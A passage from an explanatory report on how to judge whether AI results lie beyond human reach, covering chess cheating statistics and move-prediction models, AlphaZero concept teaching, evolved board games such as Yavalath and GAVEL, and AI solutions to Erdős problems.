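The calculation above assumes that a player's moves are independent, but they aren't quite. A player who understands a plan will probably find several of its moves. Regan corrects for this by lowering z by 10 to 15%. In the example, z falls to between 4.1 and 4.3, and the probability rises from one in a million to between one in 110,000 and one in 39,000.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many players are tested. Regan estimates that nearly 100,000 individual tournament performances could be tested each year. At the uncorrected odds of one in a million, an honest performance would look this suspicious about once a decade, but at the corrected odds it would happen about one to three times a year. A score is therefore weak evidence on its own if an official picked it out as the most extreme of the year. It would be much stronger if someone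 had named the player beforehand for another reason, such as a phone found in a pocket.

The rate of cheating also affects how likely it is that a player with a high score cheated. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, and one in 50 to 100 online. Suppose an honest player would reach a certain score once in 40,000 times and, for simplicity, every cheat would reach it. Among 40,000 people playing in person, with one cheat per 10,000, about four cheats and one honest player would have that score. Online, with one cheat per 100, about 400 cheats and one honest player would have it. The chance that a player with that score is innocent is therefore about 20% for in-person play and 0.25% for online play. Regan wants a z-score of about 5 before anyone reaches a verdict on statistics alone.

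A low score doesn't prove that the moves were human, either. Someone who consults an engine once a game, at the critical moment, changes too few moves for the test to detect.

### Comparing with the best human

A high score in Regan's test means that the moves were too good for a player with a particular rating. It doesn't show that they were too good for any human, because the same moves may not score high when the comparison is with the best player who ever lived.

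If the player in the example were rated 2800, they would agree with the engine about 61% of the time instead of 55%. The expected number of matches would rise to 152.5, and the same 175 matches would be only 2.9 standard deviations above it. After Regan's correction, the probability of so many matches is between about one in 230 and one in 150. If ten players of this strength each played 50 tournaments, two or three of those 500 tournaments would probably be this good, so a result that would be suspicious for the weaker player can be expected occasionally from players this strong.

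Stronger evidence would need more games. At 70% agreement, the corrected score against a 2800 player would reach 5 only after 900 to 1,000 moves, or roughly 40 games. Few human tournaments are that long, but a program can easily play 40 games.

The strength of the best human players is also hard to measure. Regan can estimate a player's rating from the quality of their moves, but one tournament gives only a rough figure. In Montreal in 1979, Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place. Regan estimates that Karpov played at 2625, give or take 155, and Tal at 2730, give or take 185. Their official ratings were 2705 and 2615, so the estimates put them in the opposite order, and the uncertainty is too large to say who played better. According to another of his talks, *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, today's elite regularly reach 2800 or more by this measure,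 so the human baseline depends on the date, as it does in Go.

Agreement with an engine is also an imperfect measure of quality. In many positions several moves are equally good, and two superhuman programs may well choose different ones. A better measure for a claim about human reach is how much the chosen moves lose by the engine's evaluation, which Regan also calculates. A player whose moves lose almost nothing over many difficult positions is extremely good, even if they rarely match the engine's first choice.

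### Asking who would find a move

Regan's model predicts human moves from an engine's evaluations. The Maia models learn to predict them directly from human games, including the mistakes. The first version used a separate neural network for each range of ratings. Maia-2 combined them into one network, but *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes that it sorts players into only 11 groups, the highest being "at least 2000". It therefore can't distinguish a strong club player from a world champion.

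In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest version of Maia. They trained it on blitz games (a few minutes per player) played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. They tested it on 884,049 positions from other blitz games, excluding the first ten moves and moves made in severe time trouble. Maia-3 predicted the human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best model.

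Maia-3 takes the exact ratings of both players as inputs, so a researcher can set up a position and see how the probability of a move changes with the player's strength. A move with a 1% probability at 1500 and 30% at 2500 is one that stronger players find. If the probability is close to zero at every rating, the model alone can't show whether people are unable to find the move or just don't like it. An engine can help separate these cases. The best candidates for moves beyond human reach are those that an engine scores much higher than every alternative and that Maia gives a low probability at every rating.

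They would only be candidates, because a small probability for one player can be a large one for a group. If each player of a certain strength has a one-in-a-thousand chance of playing a move, and a thousand of them face the position independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will play it. People also play better when they have more time. A grandmaster with half an hour may find a move that hardly anyone finds in blitz.

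Predictions of human moves are less reliable at the top of the rating scale. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves but says that such systems are designed for club players, not players rated 2500 and above. Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned sets of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000, so a user can ask what a human rated 3500 would play, although no such human exists. The answer would be an extrapolation and couldn't establish what people are capable of.

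### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Prediction can only show what people already do. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether top players could learn ideas that seemed to be missing from human chess. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

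When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in these lists, which they represented by a vector v. They took positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for a v with

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers along the preferred line and the rejected one. In other words, the concept should be more strongly present in the line that AlphaZero liked (or less strongly, if the plan was to avoid something). Of all the vectors that satisfied this, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, because this makes most of the entries zero. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

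Most of the resulting vectors were useless or represented familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it improved on other examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they compared AlphaZero's own games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. In one late layer, the numbers for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games described it better than those from human games, which removed another 27.1%.

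This is indirect evidence that the ideas were new, because it measures human chess through AlphaZero's network, and grandmasters know many ideas that might not turn up in a sample of that size. The grandmasters gave more direct evidence in their comments, calling some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop took two moves to get there instead of one, but the detour drew the black pawn forward one square, which weakened the defence of Black's king. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight three moves after the retreat and is still better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

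In the experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions to the first and last phases at random and never told the grandmasters what the concepts were.

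| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 positions before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25% to 47%. If the positions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this improvement would run from about 4 to 40 percentage points. So some improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

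The results for individual concepts are similarly uncertain. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be overwhelming evidence of improvement. But with 8 gains and 2 losses, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still fairly good evidence.

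A larger problem is that no grandmasters practised on other difficult positions for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but think this is less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a control group would have shown whether it was true. The researchers did make this kind of comparison when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

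The scoring may also have hidden some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the last phase the grandmasters often considered AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. The researchers suspect that the players still trusted their familiar strategies more. If so, the players had come closer to AlphaZero's approach than their scores suggest, but they wouldn't have played its moves in a real game.

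The first-phase scores are at least as relevant to human reach as the improvement. Before any teaching, three of the four players found some of AlphaZero's moves, even though the researchers had selected the positions for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games. So at least some of these moves were already within reach of a top grandmaster with time to think. However, one player chose the right move but missed AlphaZero's follow-up, so matching a move doesn't show that a player found the whole idea.

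The selection also made success more likely, because every concept in the experiment had already been taught to a weaker program. Many of the concepts that failed this test were probably useless or too familiar to count as new. But if AlphaZero has ideas that people can't learn, the test may well have removed them, and no grandmaster has been asked to learn the concepts it removed.

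## Board-game design: Yavalath and its successors

Go and chess programs can show how strong they are by winning, but people judge a new board game by whether they enjoy playing it. This makes it harder to test a claim that no human could have designed the game.

Procedural content generation uses algorithms to make game content, from single levels to complete sets of rules. The field's best-known complete game is Yavalath, which a program called Ludi produced in November 2007.

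### How Ludi evolved games

Cameron Browne wrote the program Ludi during his doctoral research. It stored each game as a tree of rules. One branch might describe the board and another how the game ends, with smaller branches for the details. Ludi made new games by swapping branches between existing ones or changing something inside a branch. Two such changes could turn "five in a row on a square grid" into "four in a row on a hexagonal grid".

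Ludi then played several matches of each new game against itself. In his 2012 prize entry, *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne explains that a filter removed games with serious flaws, such as a large advantage for the first player. About 98% of the games failed, and Ludi scored the rest on criteria such as balance and how long the outcome stayed uncertain. Browne had earlier asked people to rank games and checked how well each criterion matched their rankings. Ludi's scores were therefore predictions of human taste, based on games that people already knew.

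### Three in a row loses

In Yavalath, two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board of 61 cells, five along each side. A player who gets four in a row wins, but a player who gets three in a row without also getting four loses.

Suppose White has pieces on the first, second and fourth cells of a line, and the third is empty. White has no row of three, but threatens to win by filling the gap, so Black has to fill it first. If doing so would give Black a row of three on another line, Black loses whether or not Black blocks.

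According to Browne's (2011) book chapter *Yavalath*, players usually win through a series of forced moves. These can also backfire, because a forced block may create a threat that forces the attacker to play in a losing cell.

Ludi missed a serious flaw in Yavalath. In 2011 the game's publisher, Nestor Romeral Andrès, pointed out that White can always win by building a small triangle of three pieces near the centre. Human players had also missed this in more than three years and hundreds, possibly thousands, of games. Fortunately, people had played from the start with a swap rule, which Ludi had not supplied. The rule lets Black take over White's first move, which discourages White from opening too strongly. Browne notes that Ludi's filter would have rejected the game if Ludi had detected the winning opening, so Yavalath survived partly because Ludi played it badly.

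### The case for a prize

In 2012 Browne entered Yavalath for the Humies, annual awards for human-competitive results from evolutionary computing. An evolved antenna for a NASA mission had won earlier. Browne's entry is unusual because in it he argues for a machine's achievement using published criteria. An entrant has to meet at least one of the eight.

| Criterion | What the result must be | Browne's entry |
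|---|---|---|
| A | An invention that is patentable, or that improves on a patented one | Declined |
| B | At least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new | Not claimed |
| C | At least as good as a result in an archive kept by recognised experts | Claimed |
| D | Publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was made | Claimed |
| E | At least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have steadily improved | Not claimed |
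| F | At least as good as a result that counted as an achievement when it was first discovered | Claimed |
| G | A solution to a problem of indisputable difficulty | Declined |
| H | Able to hold its own in a regulated competition with people or their programs | Not claimed |

None of these criteria requires evidence that people had tried and failed to do as well, so even an entry that met all of them would not show that a result was beyond human reach. Browne did not claim criterion A because patents are rarely worth the cost for a simple board game. He did not claim G because there is no single best game, so nobody can "solve" game design.

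For C, he admitted that game design has no panel of scientific experts and instead cited BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games. In August 2011, Yavalath ranked 99th of the site's 4,365 abstract games, ahead of backgammon (112th), Othello (267th) and draughts (553rd). For D, he cited commercial publication by the Spanish company nestorgames, which had sold Yavalath and another of Ludi's games, Pentalath, since 2009. For F, he counted more than 200 abstract games from 2007, only seven of them rated higher than Yavalath.

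Publication is weak evidence of quality, because nestorgames built a catalogue of more than 80 games in three years. The ranking is better evidence, but people who rate a small publisher's abstract game have usually sought out that kind of game, while almost everyone has played draughts. Browne cautions that Yavalath is far less popular than the classics it outranked.

The entry won the gold medal. Computer scientist Lee Spector, one of the judges, told SIGEVO, the professional group for evolutionary computing, that he had enjoyed playing the game and found it extraordinary that a program could produce something so engaging.

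More recent figures are hard to compare with the 2011 ranking. An undated copy of BoardGameGeek's data, on Board Game Matcher's page *Yavalath*, lists the game as 6,942nd among all board games, not just abstract ones. BoardGameGeek ranks about 30,000 games, so Yavalath is in the top quarter. Its average rating is 7.1 out of 10, but only about 300 people have rated it. BoardGameGeek ranks games by an adjusted score that pulls those with few ratings towards the middle, and Yavalath's is 5.7.

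Other designers' reactions are better evidence that the rule was new and worth having. Browne lists six games that Yavalath directly inspired, so people could evidently build on the idea once they had seen it. In one of these games, Cross, a player wins by connecting three non-adjacent sides of the board but loses by connecting two opposite sides first.

In Pentalath, players capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. Go needs an extra rule, ko, to stop two players recapturing the same stones for ever, but Pentalath works well without one because its cells are hexagonal. Browne learned this from the game and later published an article about it. People moved Pentalath from Ludi's trapezoidal board to Yavalath's hexagonal one so that the two games could share a board, but later found that it had been better on the original.

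### Dieter Stein's unfinished game

As soon as Browne announced Yavalath, the game designer Dieter Stein said that he had once worked on a similar idea, provisionally called Quarti, but hadn't released it because he never found rules that worked. Browne presents this as Ludi succeeding where an experienced designer failed. Stein's account is also the best evidence that a person could have invented Yavalath, since he seems to have had much the same idea without a computer.

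Stein's report is weak evidence either way. He gave it after seeing Yavalath, which may have made Quarti seem more similar in hindsight. In his entry, Browne doesn't describe Stein's rules or say how long Stein worked on them. It is also hard to infer much about difficulty from a single abandoned attempt.

Once a designer had the idea of winning with a row of some length and losing with a row one shorter, the remaining search may not have been long. Trying four lengths, two kinds of grid and five board sizes would mean 40 versions, and an evening's play would probably expose most of the bad ones. Good versions don't seem especially rare, since Browne's web page *Yavalath* says that winning with five and losing with four works "surprisingly well" on a larger board.

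Yavalath was therefore new and human-competitive, though at least one person was apparently close behind. It was not beyond human reach in quality, since by Browne's own measure people made seven better abstract games in the same year.

### GAVEL and its archive of games

Ludi could handle only a fairly narrow range of rules. Its successor, Ludii, has a language that can describe more than 1,000 existing games as short programs. In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 574 of these. They removed one expression at a time from a game's code, and the model learned to fill the gap. They then used the model to alter 14 other games, removing a rule and having the model write a replacement. They kept these 14 out of the training data because a model that had memorised a game might restore the missing rule.

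GAVEL stores its games in a 40 × 40 grid of cells. Ludii describes each game by 510 features, such as whether the two sides have different rules. Todd and colleagues compressed these features into two numbers, which determine the game's cell. A new game enters the grid if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the game already there. Games therefore compete only with similar games, which keeps the search from settling on one successful type.

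The scoring starts with cheap tests. A game gets −3 if its code doesn't compile and −2 if it is unplayable. The system then plays it 100 times with random moves. It gets −1 if one side wins far more often than the other, or if players have a choice of moves in fewer than half of the positions. A game that passes gets a score between 0.01 and 1, based on six measures:

- balance, or how similar the players' win rates are
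- decisiveness, the share of games that don't end in a draw
- completion, the share of games that reach an end
- agency, the share of turns with more than one legal move
- coverage, the share of the board that pieces occupy at some point
- strategic depth, or how often a program that thinks ahead beats one that moves at random

The score is the harmonic mean of the six measures (6 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so a single very low measure can greatly reduce it. A game that gets 1 on five measures and 0.1 on the sixth scores 6/(5 + 10) = 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.85.

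GAVEL attempted 4,500 changes in each of three runs. On average, it filled 107 cells with games that scored above 0.5, including about 22 cells that no Ludii game occupied. With the same number of attempts, GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, filled 81 cells, including 15 that no Ludii game occupied. Only the difference in total cells filled was statistically significant.

Most of the measures came from only ten games between programs given a quarter of a second per move. In a fair game without draws, one side would still win at least eight times out of ten in about 11% of such tests. In a game where the first player wins 70% of the time, the score would be 5–5 in about 10% of them. The archive keeps whichever game scores higher, so it will tend to collect games whose scores were raised by chance.

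Todd and colleagues had experts try some of the high-scoring games. They singled out YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and players can capture pieces by surrounding them. The longer rows already appear in a variant on Browne's web page, but combining them with captures from Go was new.

### What an empty cell means

Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, describe three ways to measure novelty. A program can measure how far a result is from earlier ones, how far it departs from a prediction based on earlier ones, or whether it falls into an unoccupied cell of the feature space. All three depend on which earlier results and features the researchers include.

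GAVEL's archive has 1,600 cells and the Ludii collection contained 1,182 games, so the collection would leave at least 418 cells empty even if no two games shared one. People may have invented games outside the collection that belong in some of those cells. BoardGameGeek already listed more than 52,000 games in 2011.

The two numbers that determine a cell also capture only about 28% of the variation in the features, so very different games can share a cell. GAVEL sometimes adds equipment that no rule uses, such as dice, and this could move a game to another cell without changing how it plays.

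A game in an empty cell is therefore unusual compared with the games in Ludii. This doesn't show that designers had tried and failed to make such a game. They may never have tried, or they may have avoided that part of the grid because the games there are dull. Todd and colleagues say that a high score on their measures is far from sufficient evidence that a game is interesting.

Players may not notice the novelty. Gravina and colleagues blame much of the backlash against *No Man's Sky*, a 2016 video game with a vast generated universe, on worlds that didn't seem different enough. Game researchers call this the "10,000 bowls of oatmeal problem", because no two bowls are alike but nobody cares about the difference. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) scores generators on quality and diversity across 12 tasks. Khalifa and colleagues warn that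 a generator with a top score has solved only that formulation of the problem.

### Better scores without a better experience

A program can improve a game's measurements without players noticing. In *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games*, Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues (2022) evolved simple fighting games in which two characters try to knock each other off the screen. Games scored higher if they lasted about 45 seconds, had plenty of hits and resulted in similar damage to both sides. A simple program played the games during the search. Then 24 people, in pairs, played three evolved games and three random ones.

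The measured differences held in human play, where the evolved games had more hits, lasted more than twice as long and spread the damage more evenly than the random games. But wins were no more evenly divided between the two players, and people didn't consistently find the evolved games better balanced. Of the qualities that players rated, the evolved games as a group had a clear advantage only in ease of control. An evolved game was the favourite of 63% of players, but with half the games evolved and so few players, a result at least that high would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

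Some tricks that raised the score made the games worse. Many attacks in the evolved games knocked the victim back towards the attacker, which kept the fight going and produced more hits. Most people found this confusing, and some lined up a winning blow that pushed them off the stage instead of their opponent.

### Comparisons with human work

In a more recent trial, *Playing the Imitation Game*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) asked players to tell AI-made levels from human-made ones. They used 60 levels from *Super Mario Bros.* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, half made by people and half by AI. They chose the AI levels at random from those that players could complete and had no obvious visual flaws. Players identified the maker correctly 53% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. When one level had an enemy right next to the starting point, one player took it for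 a human prank, while another thought no human would make such a mistake.

Players rated levels as more fun when they believed a human had made them, and this belief mattered more than who had really made them. The study can't show whether this was because of prejudice against AI or because people who enjoyed a level concluded that a human had made it.

Public reviews provide clearer evidence of prejudice. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) examined 508,192 reviews on the games store Steam. Reviewers recommended games that used generative AI 17.9 percentage points less often than games that used procedural generation. Some said they had enjoyed a game but gave it a negative review to protest against AI. A fair comparison with human designers therefore has to hide who made each game.

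AI has come closest to beating human designers in chess puzzles. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compose positions with one solution that a chess engine finds only after a deep search. Eight strong players then rated puzzles on a scale from 0 to 3 without being told the source.

| Source of puzzles | Creativity | Fun |
|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 |
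| AI, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| AI, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 |

The AI puzzles scored higher than the book puzzles only when experienced players had chosen which AI puzzles to include. Their lead in creativity was only about half a standard error, estimated from the spread of the ratings, but their lead in fun was more convincing, at about 2.5 standard errors. However, there were only ten puzzles from each source, and the book puzzles had to pass the AI system's own tests, so they weren't necessarily the best that people have composed.

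Three well-known experts reviewed a larger selection of puzzles in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) and rarely agreed on which were best. One of them, the grandmaster Jonathan Levitt, thought the endgame compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level".

Complete board games have had weaker tests. *CoBG* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rulebooks and revises them with an AI critic trained on 180,000 player reviews. The critic gave the revised rulebooks an average score of 7.08 and published ones 7.12. But the system kept only revisions that the critic preferred, so the revised rulebooks were scored by the same critic used to select them. The critic also predicts players' preferences only roughly. Its rankings of existing games imply that it would agree with BoardGameGeek's users about which of two random games ranks higher about 68% of the time.

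Li and colleagues did have people play some of CoBG's games, but compared them only with games designed with GPT-5.4, another AI system. Players had to invent a missing rule 1.2 times per session with CoBG's games and 3.0 times with the GPT-5.4 games. The trial didn't test balance or long-term enjoyment. *Mortar* (2026), which evolved the mechanics of small video games, had ten people compare six of its own games but included none by human designers.

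Ratings from separate trials are no substitute for a direct comparison. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people rated board games that other people had invented. The median fun rating was 59.8 out of 100, compared with 42 for an earlier set of games. But the earlier set contained many deliberately dull games, so even mediocre games could look good by comparison.

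### A game beyond human design

People can enjoy a game they could never have designed, so enjoyment can still be used to judge a game beyond human design. To support a claim that an AI's game is beyond human design, researchers could give skilled designers a stated amount of time, playtesters and ordinary software, and ask for the best game they could make. Players would then try these games and the AI's without knowing who had made them, ideally for months. If 60% of players really preferred the AI's game to the best human one, the trial would need about 200 independent players for an 80% chance of detecting this. Even a clear win for the AI's game would apply only to players of that kind and designers with those resources.

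An AI's most plausible advantage is in testing. Yavalath's winning opening went unnoticed for hundreds of games or more, and a game takes about ten minutes. Two people would need 167,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, to play 1,000 variants 1,000 times each. A program could do this much faster, so the best candidate for a game beyond human design may be one with many interacting parts that are very hard to balance, rather than one with a neat rule like Yavalath's. But the program's tests would predict what people enjoy only if it played enough like a person, which was the difficulty with the fighting games. A critic trained on reviews of existing games would also be least reliable for a game unlike any of them.

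Some puzzles avoid the problem of taste because a computer can work out their difficulty exactly. For example, the sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 frame has 181,440 solvable arrangements. A computer can list them all by working backwards from the solved position, as with a chess endgame table. The last ones it reaches need 31 moves, so no person or machine can set a puzzle of this kind that needs more.

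This proves only how many moves the solution takes, and people may well find some shorter puzzles harder. It also doesn't show that the hardest arrangement is beyond human reach, since anyone could produce it by shuffling the tiles. A patient person could even complete the proof by hand, since listing one arrangement a minute, eight hours a day, would take just over a year.

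## The Erdős problems: telling a new proof from a forgotten one

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, but it is harder to settle whether a correct proof is new, because someone may have published the same result decades ago in a paper that hardly anyone has read. Mathematicians have run into this repeatedly with the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions and offered cash prizes for answers to some of them.

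### What "open" means on Thomas Bloom's website

Erdős died in 1996 and left his questions scattered over more than 1,000 papers. As Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts, Thomas Bloom began collecting them in early 2023, mainly for his own use, and put the first couple of hundred on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

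*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rough definition of "open": at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The label doesn't mean that anyone has tried to solve the problem. A change from "open" to "solved" doesn't always mean that someone has found a new proof, either. The Erdős problems site changed the status of 111 problems in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but in some cases people had only rediscovered or confirmed an old proof.

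### Ten solutions that were already in print

In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open Erdős problems into ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to an existing solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the two used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

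When people at OpenAI announced the ten solutions in October, they made it sound as if GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers that he hadn't known about. None of the ten was beyond human reach, since people had already solved them all.

The search was still useful. In the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 problems from open to solved, mostly by finding old papers. The site had roughly 700 open problems at the time, so probably at least one in 15 of them already had a published solution.

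### When a new solution turns out to be old

Terence Tao started a public record of what AI has contributed to each Erdős problem. It lists AI solutions with no known precedent separately from those later traced to earlier work. A problem can change category if someone finds the solution in an old paper. The record also covers other help from AI, such as literature searches and formal proofs.

On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to #333, a problem about sums of sets of integers. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from a language model, and they believed #333 was the first open Erdős problem such a model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that this was the second time he had made this mistake. People also matched an AI solution of #897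 to an earlier paper.

Problem #281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, was harder to judge. It starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number on the list, you choose a remainder and cross out every integer that leaves this remainder when divided by that number. For example, choosing remainder 1 for the number 2 crosses out all the odd integers. Suppose that, whichever remainders you choose, the survivors have density zero, meaning that they make up a vanishing share of all integers. Erdős and Graham asked whether some finite part of the list, the same for every choice of remainders, is then enough to bring the survivors below, say, 1%.

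In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove that the answer is yes. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The answer was later found to follow from two old theorems as well. One, by a Professor Rogers, implies that a finite list leaves the most survivors when every remainder is zero. The other, from a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős, implies that in that case the surviving share shrinks towards zero as you use more of the list. So some finite part of the list leaves less than 1% surviving when every remainder is zero, and by Rogers's theorem it leaves no larger a share for any other remainders.

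Erdős had therefore published half of the answer 44 years before he asked the question. The other half, a theorem by Rogers, was much harder to find. Rogers never published it, and it appeared in print only in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who credit it to him in a footnote. Tao found only three later papers that mention it and no copy online, and AI tools didn't identify it. Tao moved #281 to the category of solutions with a precedent, though he considered GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different".

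Problem #281 looks like a case of prior art that a model had not learned from. Nobody seems to have written down the answer before, but anyone who knew both theorems and saw the question could have deduced it in a few lines.

### 700 problems and 13 useful answers

These stories are about single problems that happened to attract attention. Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, instead tried every problem on the site that was still open in early December 2025. They used Aletheia, a system built on Google's Gemini model, to generate answers and filter out those it classified as wrong. Mathematicians then reviewed the rest.

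| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| of which already in print | 8 |
| of which apparently new | 5 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended, often one that made it trivial. A Lean proof doesn't prevent this. Sometimes Erdős had misstated the problem himself. For #75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that Bloom had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts found that Erdős had stated it wrongly there.

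For five of the eight problems already in print, Aletheia found the published solution. For the other three, it produced its own solution, and people found the earlier one afterwards. One of them, #397, was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, #1089, followed from a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered Erdős. The team read Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied these solutions. But it could have absorbed them in training and reproduced them without attribution, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

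The five apparently new results are two complete solutions and three solutions to parts of problems. The team's experts thought that none was enough for a research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. There were nine at one stage, but the number fell as people searched the literature, which was the slowest part of the project. Quanta Magazine later counted four new and nine old. The team thinks it highly plausible that people had found the remaining solutions too but hadn't considered them worth publishing. It concludes that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions.

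Hindsight can make any solution look easy, as it may have done with van den Essen's derivation of the Jacobian map. The judgement that the solutions were easy is more convincing for the Erdős problems, because people had already found and published more than half of the useful answers without a hint from AI.

### What a failed search shows

The Google figures give a rough idea of how weak a failed literature search is as evidence that a solution is new. Eight of the 13 useful answers, or 62%, were already in print. Suppose that other AI solutions to obscure problems have the same chance of being old, and that a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 AI solutions, about 615 would be old and 385 new, and the search would miss 123 of the old ones. So if the search finds nothing, there is still a 24% chance (123 out of 508) that the solution is old.

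A second search with the same success rate would reduce this to 6% if its misses were independent of the first one's. They probably aren't, because some solutions are hard for everyone to find. An old paper may use different terms, or prove a general theorem without mentioning the special case Erdős asked about. It may even predate the problem. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to #707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it, so a search for Erdős's name or wording would not have found it.

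AI has made literature searches much stronger because a language model can match two statements that mean the same thing even if they share few words. A problem that still looks open after such a search has been checked more thoroughly than most problems on Bloom's site had been before October 2025. But AI search cannot find a theorem that exists only in an undigitised book, or a solution that someone found and never wrote down.

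If hundreds of specialists know a problem, one of them would probably recognise a solution to it in an unrelated paper. An obscure problem lacks these readers and has usually had few serious attempts, so it is hard to know both whether a solution is new and whether people could have found it.

### A new result close to old ones

Barreto and Price had more success with #728 in January 2026. The problem is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the gap is 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 does divide 6! × 2! = 1,440. The AI's proof shows that, for infinitely many n, the gap can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n without a or b being close to n.

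The software engineer Nat Sothanaphan wrote up the proof with help from ChatGPT. As Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains, it has four main steps:

1. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The task is then to find m and k such that one binomial coefficient, (m + k)!/(m! k!), divides another, (2m)!/(m! m!).
2. Use a 19th-century theorem by Ernst Kummer, which gives the number of times a prime p divides the second coefficient. This equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For instance, adding 3 to itself in binary (11 + 11 = 110) takes two carries, and 6!/(3! 3!) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.
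3. Look for an m that produces many carries for every small prime at once. None of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k may be divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime.
4. Count the values of m between M and 2M that fail one of these conditions. For large M there are too few failures to fill the whole range, so at least one m works.

People contributed mainly by deciding what the question was. Erdős's wording was vague and allowed trivial answers. After Barreto posted a first proof on 4 January, users of the site agreed on a more sensible version of the question, which that proof didn't fully answer. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to adapt its argument, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, turned the result into a Lean proof by 6 January.

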